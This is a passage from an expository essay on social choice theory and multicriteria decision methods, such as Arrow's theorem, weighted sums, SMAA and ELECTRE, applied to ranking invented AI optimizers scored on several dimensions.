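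D can't come first by this rule either, as long as A and B are present. The logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, so the earlier proof still works if we mix the logarithms of A's and B's scores instead of the scores themselves. A mix of 40 per cent A and 60 per cent B has a profile of about (26.4, 22.2, 4.6, 45.5, 5.3), which beats D on every dimension. If D's strength rose to 28 bits, some exponents would put it first, whereas with the weighted sum it would have to rise to 34.

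Multiplying scores requires each one to have a true zero. If any score is zero, the product is zero, so a system with no robustness at all would rank level with one that can do nothing. For strength, the zero also depends on the reference distribution, which the tester chose. Suppose the tester wants to give no credit for results that a person could reach without effort, and so replaces the reference distribution with its own best 1/1,024. All four systems do better than that, so each loses exactly 10 bits, leaving A with 30, B with 10, C with 5 and D with 16. The products become B 1,152,000, D 192,000, C 120,000 and A 72,000, and D has overtaken C. A weighted sum would have kept the same order, because every total would fall by the same amount. Changing the size of a unit has the opposite effect, since it can change the order under a weighted sum but not under a product.

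## What can be proved about combining unlike scales

Changing a unit can reverse the order of A and B under a weighted sum but never under a product, so the type of scale seems to limit which rules for combining scores make sense. Economists have proved theorems about such limits, mostly while studying how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking of policies or candidates. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) applies these theorems to concepts with several dimensions, such as democracy or biodiversity, by treating each dimension as a voter.

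When we compare optimizers, the systems are the candidates and the five dimensions are the voters. Each dimension's ballot ranks the systems by their scores on that dimension. An *aggregation function* is any rule that turns the ballots, or the scores behind them, into an overall ranking. The weighted sum, the weighted minimum and the product are all aggregation functions.

The analogy has limits. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, who apply it to adjectives such as "healthy", point out that fairness requires treating voters equally, whereas some dimensions may matter more than others. Hedden and Nebel add that we can plausibly measure everyone's welfare on the same type of scale, but have no reason to expect this of a concept's dimensions.

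### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known theorem in 1951. He assumed that preferences are ordinal and that we cannot compare their strength between people. For optimizers, this means we know only which of two systems leads on each dimension. Arrow also set five conditions, which we can restate for optimizers:

- The rule returns a complete and transitive ranking (*ordering*).
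- It works for any scores the systems might have (*unrestricted domain*).
- If X scores higher than Y on every dimension, X ranks above Y (*weak Pareto*).
- The order of X and Y depends only on the scores of X and Y (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
- There is no dimension on which a lead always guarantees a higher overall rank (*non-dictatorship*).

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that the result also applies directly to one person ranking options by several criteria.

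Majority rule, which ranks X above Y if X leads on more dimensions, meets every condition except ordering. Here are three more invented systems, compared on three dimensions:

| System | Strength (bits) | Breadth (environments) | Horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| F | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| G | 10 | 30 | 8 |

E beats F on strength and horizon, F beats G on strength and breadth, and G beats E on breadth and horizon. The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described cycles of this kind in 1785. Majority rule ranks A, B, C and D without a cycle, in the order B, C, D, A, but a rule that works only for some scores doesn't satisfy unrestricted domain.

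The three systems also show why a cleverer rule would not help. Call a group of dimensions *decisive* if a system that leads on all of them always ranks higher, whatever its other scores. Suppose that strength and horizon together are decisive. E beats F on both, so it ranks above F overall. If E also ranks above G, their overall order agrees only with strength, because G beats E on breadth and horizon. If E doesn't rank above G, then G is at least as good as E and therefore better than F. The overall order of F and G then agrees only with horizon, because F beats G on strength and breadth. Independence and weak Pareto extend this result to every pair of systems, so in either case a single dimension is a dictator. Weak Pareto makes all the dimensions together decisive, and repeating this argument shrinks the decisive group until one dimension is left.

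Scoring each system against a reference group can still rank the systems in a cycle. But Klimenko's *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) shows that the order of at least two systems then depends on the group. With F as the reference, E ranks above G because E beats F and G loses to F, but with E as the reference, G ranks above E because G beats E.

### What ordinal scores allow

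If the scores are only ordinal, we have to give up one of Arrow's conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider weak Pareto almost beyond dispute and find a dictatorial dimension implausible for most concepts, because the other dimensions could then only break ties. If the scores must stay ordinal, they think the most attractive option is to relax the ordering condition by giving up transitivity or completeness.

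Majority rule becomes possible if the overall ranking doesn't have to be transitive. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with ordinal scores, it is the only rule that works for all scores, treats all systems alike, treats all dimensions alike, and moves a system ahead of one it was tied with overall when one dimension shifts in its favour.

Giving up completeness leads back to dominance. John Weymark proved in 1984 that Pareto dominance is the only rule for ordinal scores that meets all of these conditions:

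- It is transitive, though it may leave pairs unranked.
- It works for all scores, and the order of two systems depends only on their own scores.
- It ranks X above Y whenever X dominates Y.
- It treats all dimensions alike.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that either result matters much for adjectives, because both assume that dimensions are treated equally. This objection is more damaging to majority rule than to dominance. B beats A by three dimensions to two, but if a tester split efficiency into energy efficiency and data efficiency, and A led on both, A and B would tie at three each. Under dominance, they are incomparable before and after the split. D'Ambrosio and Hedden also object that dominance leaves far too many pairs unranked.

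We could instead keep completeness and require only "better than" to be transitive, not ties. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that, given Arrow's other conditions, any such rule has an *oligarchy*, a group of dimensions that together determine the ranking. An optimizer that is better than another on every dimension in the group ranks above it, and one that is worse on any of them cannot. One such rule counts every incomparable pair as a tie, and its oligarchy contains all five dimensions. Under this rule, A ties with both B and C, although B ranks above C.

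If we give up independence, we can use the *Borda count*, which gives each system points for its place on each ballot and adds them up. With four systems, first place gets 4 points and last place gets 1. If we give B and C 4 points each for their tie on robustness, B gets 16 in total, C and D tie at 12, and A gets 11. If we remove B, first place gets 3 points and C leads D by 11 to 10, although neither has changed.

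### What richer scores allow

Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when each dimension has an interval scale, if we cannot compare dimensions with one another. So knowing that A's lead over D in strength is more than twice D's lead over B doesn't help unless we can relate bits to hours or environments. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004) extends the problem to several people who each have several dimensions of welfare. Too little comparability between people makes one person a dictator, and too little between dimensions makes one dimension dominant. A panel of judges who each score optimizers on several dimensions would face both problems.

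Other kinds of information do make complete rankings possible:

| What the scores tell us | Example | A rule this allows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which levels match across dimensions | 8 hours is as good a score as 60 environments | Ranking by the lowest score | The matching levels |
| Whether each score reaches a pass mark | 3 hours is the minimum | Counting failures, with one dimension to break ties | The pass marks and the tie-breaker |
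| Which differences match across dimensions | An hour is worth ten environments | Weighted sum | The weights |
| Ratios within each dimension, with no negative scores | 8 hours is twice 4 hours | Product with exponents | The exponents |

The tie-breaker in the second row is necessary to satisfy weak Pareto. Without one, two systems that fail the same number of pass marks would tie even if one scored higher on all five dimensions.

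Even if differences on one dimension can be compared with differences on another, the weighted sum is not the only possible rule. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers singled out the sum in 1977, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that they had to assume the dimensions are treated equally. It is also unclear where the comparisons would come from. Hedden and Nebel call it nonsensical to compare how free a country's elections are with how well it protects civil liberties, and an hour of planning and an extra environment seem just as different. A sum can still use one user's exchange rates as weights, but it then measures how useful the system is to that user.

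Taking a product doesn't require comparing one dimension with another. Suppose a system with 2 hours and 60 environments ties with one that has 4 hours and 30 environments. On separate ratio scales, we can double all the horizon figures and multiply all the breadth figures by two thirds without losing information, so 4 hours and 40 environments must tie with 8 hours and 20. If doubling the horizon compensates for halving the breadth for one pair of systems, it must do so for every pair, and a product has this property.

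Kai-Yuen Tsui and Weymark proved in 1997 that, if no score is negative, only rules that multiply the scores, each raised to a non-negative exponent, give a complete and transitive ranking that meets weak Pareto, stays the same when the unit of each dimension is changed separately, and is *continuous*. Continuity means that if X ranks above Y, sufficiently small changes to their scores will not reverse the order. It excludes, for example, ranking by strength and using breadth only to break ties. The theorem doesn't determine the exponents, but also requiring equal treatment of dimensions would make them equal.

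### Dimensions on different types of scale

So far, all the dimensions have had the same type of scale. Suppose instead that the horizon is measured in hours, on a ratio scale, but robustness is only ordinal. The tester knows that B and C survive harsher disturbances than D, and D harsher ones than A, but doesn't trust the percentages. One option is to use only the order of the horizons, but Arrow's theorem then applies again. Another is to give robustness extra structure, for instance with Borda points. Hedden and Nebel object that the first option discards useful information and the second is arbitrary.

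Anna Khmelnitskaya proved in a series of papers that the problem goes deeper. Hedden and Nebel state one version of her result for at least three options. The dimensions must divide into two or more groups, with no comparisons between dimensions in different groups. Each group must have one of seven types of scale:

- ordinal, with or without comparisons between the group's dimensions
- interval, with no comparisons, comparable differences or full comparability
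- ratio, with no comparisons or full comparability

Under these assumptions, no rule that returns complete and transitive rankings can meet all of the following conditions:

- unrestricted domain, independence of irrelevant alternatives, weak Pareto and continuity
- *Pareto indifference*: two options with equal scores on every dimension rank equally
- *informational invariance across subgroups*: the ranking stays the same if we convert each group's scores in any way that its scale type permits, independently of the other groups
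- *weak subgroup nondictatorship*: there is no group whose scores alone determine the whole ranking

The last condition is weak because it rules out only a dictator that leaves the other dimensions no role, not even in breaking ties. If the dimensions in the dictating group can't be compared with one another, a single dimension determines everything.

We can show this directly for two dimensions. Suppose a rule ranks two systems equally, one with a robustness of 60 and a horizon of 2 hours, and the other with a robustness of 30 and a horizon of 4 hours.

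1. Robustness is only ordinal, so we can relabel 30 as 50 and keep 60 as it is. The tie must remain, so the 4-hour system ranks the same with a robustness of 30 or 50.
2. Relabelling 50 as 60 and keeping 30 shows that it also ranks the same with 30 or 60.
3. Expressing the horizon in units of two hours turns 4 into 2, so the same must be true of a system with a horizon of 2 hours.
4. All four combinations of these scores therefore tie. But a system with 60 and 4 hours is better on both dimensions than one with 30 and 2 hours, so weak Pareto forbids the tie.

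A lead in horizon can therefore never exactly offset a lead in robustness. Suppose the system with robustness 30 and a 4-hour horizon ranks above the one with robustness 60 and a 2-hour horizon. If we gradually shorten the first system's horizon, continuity implies that it must tie with the second before it can fall behind. A tie is impossible while its horizon is still longer, so it stays ahead at any horizon above 2 hours, even 2.001. By relabelling again, we can show that any lead in horizon beats any lead in robustness. When the horizons are equal, weak Pareto and continuity force a tie, so robustness has no influence. If the system with robustness 60 ranks higher instead, the same reasoning shows that only robustness affects the ranking.

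If we use all five dimensions and can't compare scores between them, Khmelnitskaya's theorem allows only rankings by a single dimension. However, the theorem's unrestricted domain includes negative scores, and an optimizer's scores can't be negative. If we allow only positive scores, Tsui and Weymark's theorem still requires a product, and robustness can't be multiplied with other scores because it is ordinal, so relabelling its levels could reverse the result. The only rules left are to rank by robustness alone, or to ignore robustness and multiply powers of the other four scores. With equal exponents, the second rule gives the order B, D, C, A. C ranked above D under the full product only because of its higher robustness.

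### Escapes that work only sometimes

Hedden and Nebel don't accept that concepts with mixed scales are meaningless, so they look for a condition to reject. Dominance satisfies the other conditions if we allow incomplete rankings. But Hedden and Nebel are sympathetic to the view, which Nebel has defended with Dorr and Zuehl, that "at least as good as" always gives a complete and transitive ranking.

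We could also ask only for a winner instead of a full ranking. That would be enough for a buyer who needs one system, but it wouldn't explain what it means for C to be a better optimizer than D when neither wins. There are also impossibility theorems for rules that pick winners, and Hedden and Nebel suspect that one exists for mixed scales.

Hedden and Nebel would keep weak Pareto even when a dimension has an ideal level beyond which more is worse, by redefining the dimension as closeness to the ideal. They also consider allowing comparisons between groups, but find these even harder to make sense of when the dimensions have different types of scale.

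Giving up continuity makes it possible to rank by horizon and use robustness to break ties. But then one extra minute of planning outweighs any difference in robustness. Hedden and Nebel construct a subtler rule for one ordinal group, whose levels are comparable, and one interval group, whose differences are comparable:

1. Compare the lowest scores in the ordinal group.
2. If they tie, compare the sums of the scores in the interval group.
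3. If these tie too, return to the ordinal group and compare the second-lowest scores, and so on.

Neither group always prevails, but the smallest drop in the lowest ordinal score still outweighs any gain elsewhere.

Even without continuity, the other conditions have strange consequences if we also require a lead on one dimension to count when all others tie. Suppose a tester records each system's lead over a baseline system, so that scores can be negative. If a system that is 1 bit stronger than the baseline but plans 1 hour less far ahead ranks above it, so must a system that is 0.01 bits stronger and plans 7 hours less far ahead, because a change of units turns one pair of scores into the other. Hedden and Nebel accept that rules giving one dimension priority over the others suit some concepts. For example, a scientist might put fit with noise-free data ahead of every other virtue of a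 theory.

The last way around the theorem that Hedden and Nebel find too narrow is to deny that the ranking depends only on the scores. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that an option can't change its scores without becoming a different option, so we don't need a rule that covers all possible scores. Hedden and Nebel reply that we often don't know the scores in advance, and that a version of the theorem holds even when we do, provided that the options are varied enough and equal scores are always treated equally.

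Michael Morreau questions equal treatment because simplicity might matter more in physics than in ecology. Someone might similarly say that breadth matters less for chess programs than for assistants. Hedden and Nebel suspect that such cases show only that we haven't yet found the basic dimensions. A simpler reply for optimizers is that a user comparing a chess program with an assistant has one purpose in mind and can use the same weights for both.

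### Numbers and quantities

Hedden and Nebel respond that the theorem assumes too restrictive a view of how measurement limits aggregation. If every horizon figure doubles, the systems with 2, 8, 4 and 3 now have 4, 16, 8 and 6. The tester may have switched from hours to half-hours, or every system may really plan twice as far. A change of unit should not change a ranking, but a real doubling reasonably could. For a user with a three-hour job, doubling a horizon from 2 hours to 4 is decisive, while doubling it from 4 to 8 makes no difference.

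The standard framework can't distinguish these cases because its profiles contain only numbers. As a result, two of the theorem's conditions are plausible only under conflicting interpretations of those numbers. Independence requires the rule to order two systems the same way whenever their numbers are the same, which makes sense only if the same number always means the same amount. The invariance condition makes sense only if a change of unit can make the same number mean different amounts.

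Hedden and Nebel therefore replace the numbers with the quantities they stand for, such as 8 hours, or with levels of robustness that have an order but no numerical values. This follows earlier work by Nebel and by Morreau and Weymark. Switching to half-hours then changes nothing, because 8 hours and 16 half-hours are the same quantity. For the theorem to still hold, one would have to require the ranking to stay the same even if every system really planned twice as far.

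One argument for this stronger requirement is that if every length of time had doubled, perhaps nobody could tell the difference, or perhaps there would be no difference. Another is that rules that meet the requirement may be simpler. But Hedden and Nebel point out that these arguments rely on far more contentious claims than the idea that changing units shouldn't matter. They allow that the requirement may hold for some concepts, such as "bigger than".

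Rejecting the stronger requirement also weakens the case for products, because the proof that only products are suitable on separate ratio scales relied on the same kind of invariance. A weighted sum also gives the same ranking after a switch from hours to half-hours if the tester converts the weights along with the scores.

### Whether this picks out a ranking

Hedden and Nebel say they are not defending any particular rule, and they give one only to show that the remaining conditions are compatible. To apply it, one chooses a number for each level of an ordinal dimension, a unit difference for an interval dimension and a unit quantity for a ratio dimension, then adds up the resulting values.

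Suppose we apply it to horizon and robustness, with one point per hour of horizon and 1, 2 or 3 points for low, medium or high robustness. A system with 8 hours and medium robustness gets 10 points and beats one with 4 hours and high robustness, which gets 7. If high robustness earns 10 points instead of 3, the second system wins by 14 to 10. Both sets of numbers preserve the order of the robustness levels, and the reply to Khmelnitskaya gives no reason to prefer either.

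Each set of numbers determines how many hours make up for a step in robustness, so a critic could object that this brings back the comparison between dimensions that Hedden and Nebel called nonsensical. Hedden and Nebel can answer that this exchange rate follows from the overall ranking and doesn't require hours and robustness to be amounts of the same thing. That seems right as a defence of the concept, but a buyer still has to find the exchange rate.

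Hedden and Nebel see the large number of possible rules as a virtue, since different concepts may combine their dimensions differently. They expect new conditions specific to each concept to narrow the choice, but allow that it may sometimes be indeterminate which rule applies. D'Ambrosio and Hedden go further, arguing that a comparative such as "healthier than" is incoherent if no rule fits it, precise if exactly one does, and vague if several do. They think vagueness is the most likely outcome, and that replacing numbers with quantities strengthens the case for it by allowing more rules.

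The extra conditions for "better optimizer" would have to come mainly from the job. For example, a requirement to plan at least three hours ahead rules out A.

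## Ranking with incomplete information about the weights

People who compare optimizers for a particular job usually know something about the weights but not their exact values. The operator of a power grid may be sure that robustness matters more than energy use but unable to say how much more. Pareto dominance doesn't use this knowledge. In terms of weighted sums, X dominates Y only if no set of weights gives Y a higher total. If X scored lower on even one dimension, putting nearly all the weight on that dimension would give Y the higher total. A single weighted sum requires exact values for all five weights, which users usually don't have. Several methods use only the information that the user has.

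The weighted-sum examples below divide each score by the group's best score on that dimension, so the top score on every dimension is 1.

| | Strength | Breadth | Horizon | Robustness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| B minus A | −0.50 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

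### Knowing only the order of importance

Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), in *Ranking with Partial Information*, derived conditions under which partial information about the weights is enough to rank two options, and applied them to materials for containing nuclear waste. A user who knows only the order of importance of the dimensions can subtract Y's score from X's on each one and add up the differences, starting with the most important dimension. X is at least as good as Y under all weights that respect this order if and only if no running total is negative.

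Suppose the order, from most to least important, is robustness, breadth, horizon, strength, efficiency. The running totals for B minus A are 0.50, 1.42, 2.17, 1.67 and 1.17. All are positive, so B wins. Five extreme weightings show why the test works.

| Weighting | Running total | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| All the weight on robustness | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A half each on robustness and breadth | 1.42 | 0.71 |
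| A third each on robustness, breadth and horizon | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| A quarter each on these three and strength | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| A fifth each on all five dimensions | 1.17 | 0.23 |

Each lead is the running total divided by the number of dimensions that share the weight. Any weights that respect the order are a mixture of these five weightings, and B's lead under the mixture is the average of the five leads, weighted by their shares in the mixture. If none of the five leads is negative, the average can't be negative, but if one is, the weighting in its row puts A ahead.

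The same order of importance puts B above C and D, and C above A and D. Only A and D remain unranked, whereas dominance left five of the six pairs unranked. The running totals for D minus A are 0.17, 0.42, 0.54, 0.19 and −0.18, so A leads if all five weights are equal, but D leads whenever efficiency gets less than 11 per cent of the weight.

If strength comes first, the running total for B minus A starts at −0.50, so B doesn't win under all weights consistent with that order. A doesn't either, because B wins with equal weights, which are compatible with every order. Of the 120 possible orders of importance, 60 put B above A and the other 60 don't determine which is better. Someone who cares almost entirely about strength therefore has to say more than "strength matters most" to get a ranking. For example, A wins whenever strength and efficiency together get more than 65 per cent of the weight,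 and B at least ties whenever they get 50 per cent or less, however the user divides the rest.

Saying that robustness "matters more" than breadth also has a precise meaning here that a user might not intend. It means that going from 0 to 60 per cent robustness is worth at least as much as going from 0 to 60 environments, because 60 is the best score on both. If B and C drop out, the best scores become 40 per cent and 20 environments, and the same statement then describes a different preference. The running totals for D minus A become 0.25, 1.00, 1.33, 0.98 and 0.61, so D now beats A under every weighting that respects the order. This problem is related to rank reversal, and the remedy is again to fix the reference scores before looking at the systems.

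### Learning about the weights from choices

Users may find it easier to choose between two systems than to rank abstract dimensions. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start from a few such choices, consider every model of the user's preferences that fits these choices, and accept only the conclusions that hold under all of these models.

Knowing one of a user's preferences among the four invented systems can be enough to infer another. Suppose a user whose preferences follow some weighted sum prefers D to A. The profile halfway between A and B has a higher total than D for any positive weights, so it must also have a higher total than A. This is possible only if B's total is higher than A's, so the user must also prefer B to A, whatever the units. By the same argument, a user who prefers D to B must prefer A to B.

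No weighted sum fits the preferences of someone who prefers D to both. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* lists three things to check when a user has only partly specified their preferences: whether the information is consistent, whether it implies that one option is better than another, and whether an option could be the best under any preferences that fit. D shows why the last check is separate, because no single system beats D under all weights, but no weights put it first. If a user insists on D, perhaps because the job needs 25 bits in 20 environments, they should give up the weighted sum rather than D.

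### The share of weightings that favour each system

When the information leaves a pair unranked, we can still ask what share of the weightings that fit the information favours each option. Lahdelma and colleagues introduced a method for this in 1998, called *stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA). As *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes it, a computer draws a set of weights at random, ranks the options with those weights, and repeats this many times. The share of draws in which an option takes a given position is its *acceptability* for that position. The average of the weights that put an option first is its *central weight vector*, which shows the priorities that would lead someone to choose it.

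If we draw the five weights evenly from all sets that add up to 1, A comes first in about 19 per cent of draws and B in 81 per cent. C never comes first because B dominates it, and D is one of the profiles that no weighted sum selects.

| System | Comes first | Average weights when first: strength | Breadth | Horizon | Robustness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19% | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
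| B | 81% | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

We can also work out A's share by hand. We can draw five weights evenly by drawing five independent waiting times from the same exponential distribution (the distribution of the time until an event that is equally likely to happen at every moment) and dividing each by their sum. The division doesn't affect which one leads, so A is ahead when its leads on strength and efficiency, each multiplied by its waiting time, add up to more than B's three leads multiplied by theirs. These products are also exponential waiting times, with averages of 0.50 and 0.50 for A and 0.50, 0.75 and 0.92 for B.

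An exponential wait has no memory, which means that the time left has the same distribution however long the wait has already lasted. When one of B's waits runs against one of A's, B's ends first with probability 0.50/(0.50 + the average length of B's wait). For B's three waits, this is 1/2, 2/5 and 6/17. A can win in two ways:

- All three of B's waits end during A's first. The probability is 1/2 × 2/5 × 6/17, or 7.1 per cent.
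- A's first wait ends during one of B's, but the rest of B's waits end during A's second. The probability is 7.1 per cent × (1/2 + 3/5 + 11/17), or 12.3 per cent. The fractions in brackets are the chances that A's wait ends first against each of B's.

The sum is 19.4 per cent.

The figure of 81 per cent is the share of the space of weights that favours B. It would be the probability that B is the better optimizer only for someone who considered all weights equally likely. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) treats the distribution of the weights as information about the user's preferences, which seems right, because a different distribution can give a very different answer. Suppose we draw the total weight of strength and efficiency uniformly between 0 and 1, divide it uniformly at random between those two dimensions, and divide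 the remainder uniformly at random among the other three. Each step is uniform, but A's share rises from 19 to about 41 per cent. Drawing all five weights uniformly at once favours B partly because B leads on three of the five dimensions.

The choice of normalization also matters. If we divide breadth and robustness by their maximum of 100 instead of the group's best score of 60, A's share rises to about 30 per cent. Acceptability also depends on which systems are in the group. A beats D under 60 per cent of weightings when all four are present, but under only 26 per cent when B and C are absent.

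The method is more useful when the user restricts the weights first. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) explains that any preferences the user can state become constraints on the weights, and the computer draws only weights that satisfy them. For example, if the order of importance is strength, robustness, breadth, horizon, efficiency, the running totals can't rank A and B, but A leads in only 23 per cent of the weightings that follow the order. If the order is strength, efficiency, robustness, breadth, horizon, A leads in 90 per cent. Many people would regard 90 per cent as enough to choose A, although the method sets no threshold.

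Acceptability analysis can show how fragile a published ranking is. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) applies it to country rankings and reports the probability that each country takes each position, instead of one fixed order.

### Votes and vetoes

*Outranking* methods don't add scores at all. Bernard Roy and his colleagues at the consultancy SEMA proposed the first of them, ELECTRE I, in the mid-1960s, according to Figueira, Mousseau and Roy (2016), in *ELECTRE Methods*. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, explains that the approach grew out of practical difficulties with giving every option a single value. In ELECTRE I, X *outranks* Y if it meets two conditions:

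- The dimensions on which X is at least as good as Y have a large enough share of the votes. The user sets the number of votes for each dimension and the required share, called the *concordance level*.
- X is not too far behind on any other dimension. The user sets a *veto threshold* for each dimension, and a deficit above the threshold blocks the outranking.

In this example, each dimension has equal weight, the concordance level is 60 per cent, and only strength has a veto, which applies to deficits of more than 22 bits.

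| Pair | Majority | Deficit in strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B, 3 of 5 | 20 bits | B outranks A |
| A and C | C, 3 of 5 | 25 bits | incomparable |
| A and D | D, 3 of 5 | 14 bits | D outranks A |
| B and C | B, 5 of 5 | none | B outranks C |
| B and D | B, 3 of 5 | 6 bits | B outranks D |
| C and D | C, 3 of 5 | 11 bits | C outranks D |

C and A are incomparable because C has the majority but is vetoed, and A has too few votes. Outranking isn't transitive, since C outranks D and D outranks A, but C doesn't outrank A. B and A are ranked only because 20 bits is below the veto threshold. With a threshold of 15 bits, they would also be incomparable.

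ELECTRE I was designed to recommend a choice. It looks for a group of options in which none outranks another and at least one member outranks each option outside the group. With the veto at 22 bits, the group contains only B. With the veto at 15 bits, it contains A and B. The second result is odd because D outranks A. A is included because B outranks D, which keeps D out of the group, and B doesn't outrank A. A buyer might reasonably object to shortlisting A when D is available.

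Cycles are a more serious problem. Systems E, F and G, which formed a cycle under majority rule, also form one here if each of their three dimensions has one vote and there are no vetoes. ELECTRE I merges the systems in a cycle before it makes a recommendation. A stricter rule can also break the cycle. If a deficit of more than 15 bits in strength triggers a veto, G no longer outranks E and the two become incomparable. If the concordance level is above two thirds, all three systems are incomparable.

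Such cycles also occur in real data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines results for 23 language models on MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers, Qwen1.5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 and faster, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. The researchers searched the available measures of accuracy and efficiency three at a time and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that cycles are easy to find, but not how often they would appear with three measures chosen in advance.

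Gordienko and colleagues also identify conditions under which majority rule produces no cycles. One is that the results are *single-peaked*, meaning that we can order the systems so that the scores on each dimension rise to one peak and then fall. For example, in the order A, D, B, C, strength and efficiency fall from the start, breadth and horizon peak at B, and robustness rises to B and stays level. E, F and G have no such order, because each is last on one dimension and the middle system of three can never be last in a single-peaked order. In their data, 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, each with at least three measures, were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. A tester can check whether results are single-peaked before relying on votes.

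Bouyssou proves in *Outranking relations* that ELECTRE I can produce any pattern of "outranks" and "doesn't outrank" among a finite number of options, given suitable scores, votes and thresholds. Using ELECTRE I therefore doesn't guarantee an orderly relation. The proof gives half of the votes to a criterion on which all options tie, so that everything outranks everything else unless there is a veto. It then adds one minor criterion for each arrow that should be missing, with scores that trigger a veto for that pair only. Bouyssou also shows that votes can produce any pattern without vetoes. These constructions use many criteria, up to 13 for four options if there are vetoes, so five dimensions may produce fewer patterns.

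The method also has advantages over dominance and weighted sums. Dominance is the special case in which the concordance level is 100 per cent or every deficit triggers a veto. Lowering the level or raising the veto thresholds ranks more pairs, but makes the relation what Bouyssou calls "somewhat riskier". Small errors do less harm than under dominance. If a new measurement put C slightly ahead on robustness, B would no longer dominate C but would still have four votes out of five against it. Changing the units of a score doesn't affect the result, as long as the tester converts the thresholds too.

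The votes only determine which groups of dimensions reach the required share, so giving strength two votes doesn't set an exchange rate between bits and the other dimensions. If strength and efficiency each get two votes and the rest one, A has four votes out of seven against B, or 57 per cent, so neither system outranks the other at the 60 per cent level. Bouyssou suggests finding suitable votes and thresholds by asking people about imaginary but realistic options, and sees little sense in searching for their true values. He advises varying them to see whether the recommendation changes. *Multiple criteria decision analysis with the SRF-II method* (2020), a study of new uses for a historical building, combines this voting method with acceptability analysis. It applies a later version, ELECTRE III, with all the votes that fit the stated preferences, and reports how often one option is preferred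 to another and how often the two are incomparable.

A veto seems easier to justify than an exact exchange rate, since a user who can't say how many environments make up for one bit may still know that a deficit of 25 bits rules a system out. But a threshold creates a sharp boundary. At a deficit of 22 bits, strength counts as just one of five dimensions, while at 22.1 bits it can override the other four. ELECTRE III softens this by phasing in the veto between two thresholds, so the user has to supply more numbers.

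### Using the results of individual tests

The methods so far all start from one score per dimension, but a benchmark's results on many separate tests hold more information. *Generalized stochastic dominance* uses that information and needs no weights for the dimensions. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz, Schollmeyer and co-authors, 2022) uses it to compare classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories.

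Like ordinary stochastic dominance, it compares averages under a whole set of utility functions, but it does so for results on several measures at once. Some measures, such as accuracy, may be on a scale where differences have meaning, while others are only ordinal. A utility function is admissible if it meets two conditions:

- A result that is at least as good on every measure has at least as high a utility.
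- Larger improvements on the measures with meaningful differences count for at least as much as smaller ones, provided that the ordinal measures don't point the other way.

One classifier dominates another if its average utility over the data sets is at least as high under every admissible function. For example, suppose the first classifier has accuracies of 0.70 and 0.90 on two data sets, the second has 0.75 and 0.80, and all four runs are equally fast. The first doesn't stochastically dominate the second in the ordinary sense, because its lowest accuracy is lower. But the second condition makes equal gains in accuracy count equally when speed is the same, so only the average accuracy matters, and the first classifier dominates because its average is 0.80 and the second's is 0.775.

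*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) defines the *GSD-front* as the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates in this sense. The paper proves that the GSD-front is a subset of the Pareto front, the set left after removing every classifier that another one beats across all data sets. Its example compares three classifiers on accuracy and training time.

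| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70, slow | 0.80, medium | 0.90, fast | 0.95, slow |
| Second | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Third | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

The second classifier beats the first on every data set, so the first isn't on the Pareto front. The second and third are both on it, because each beats the other on two data sets. If the four data sets are equally likely, however, the third has a better spread of results. One of its results, a slow 0.99, is better than the second's slow 0.96, and its other three are the same as the second's other three. Only the third classifier is therefore on the GSD-front. This is the right answer for someone who doesn't know which kind of data will come next, but the second is the better choice for someone who knows that their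 data will resemble the fourth data set.

The main experiment compared seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time, using 80 data sets from OpenML, a platform for sharing data sets and results. Because running times depend on the computer, Jansen and colleagues sorted them into categories and used only the order of the categories. The Pareto front contained all seven classifiers, while the GSD-front contained three: random forests, k-nearest neighbours and CART, a method that builds a single decision tree. CART dominated the other four, including xGBoost, which combines many trees.

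Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that this result is surprising. Ranking by accuracy alone is close to one of the admissible utility functions, so CART must have had at least as high an average accuracy as xGBoost on these data. They checked OpenML's figures, which confirmed the result, but they say the data are less representative because users can upload results for models with varying settings. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about which classifiers are best, though it still shows that the method can narrow seven candidates to three.

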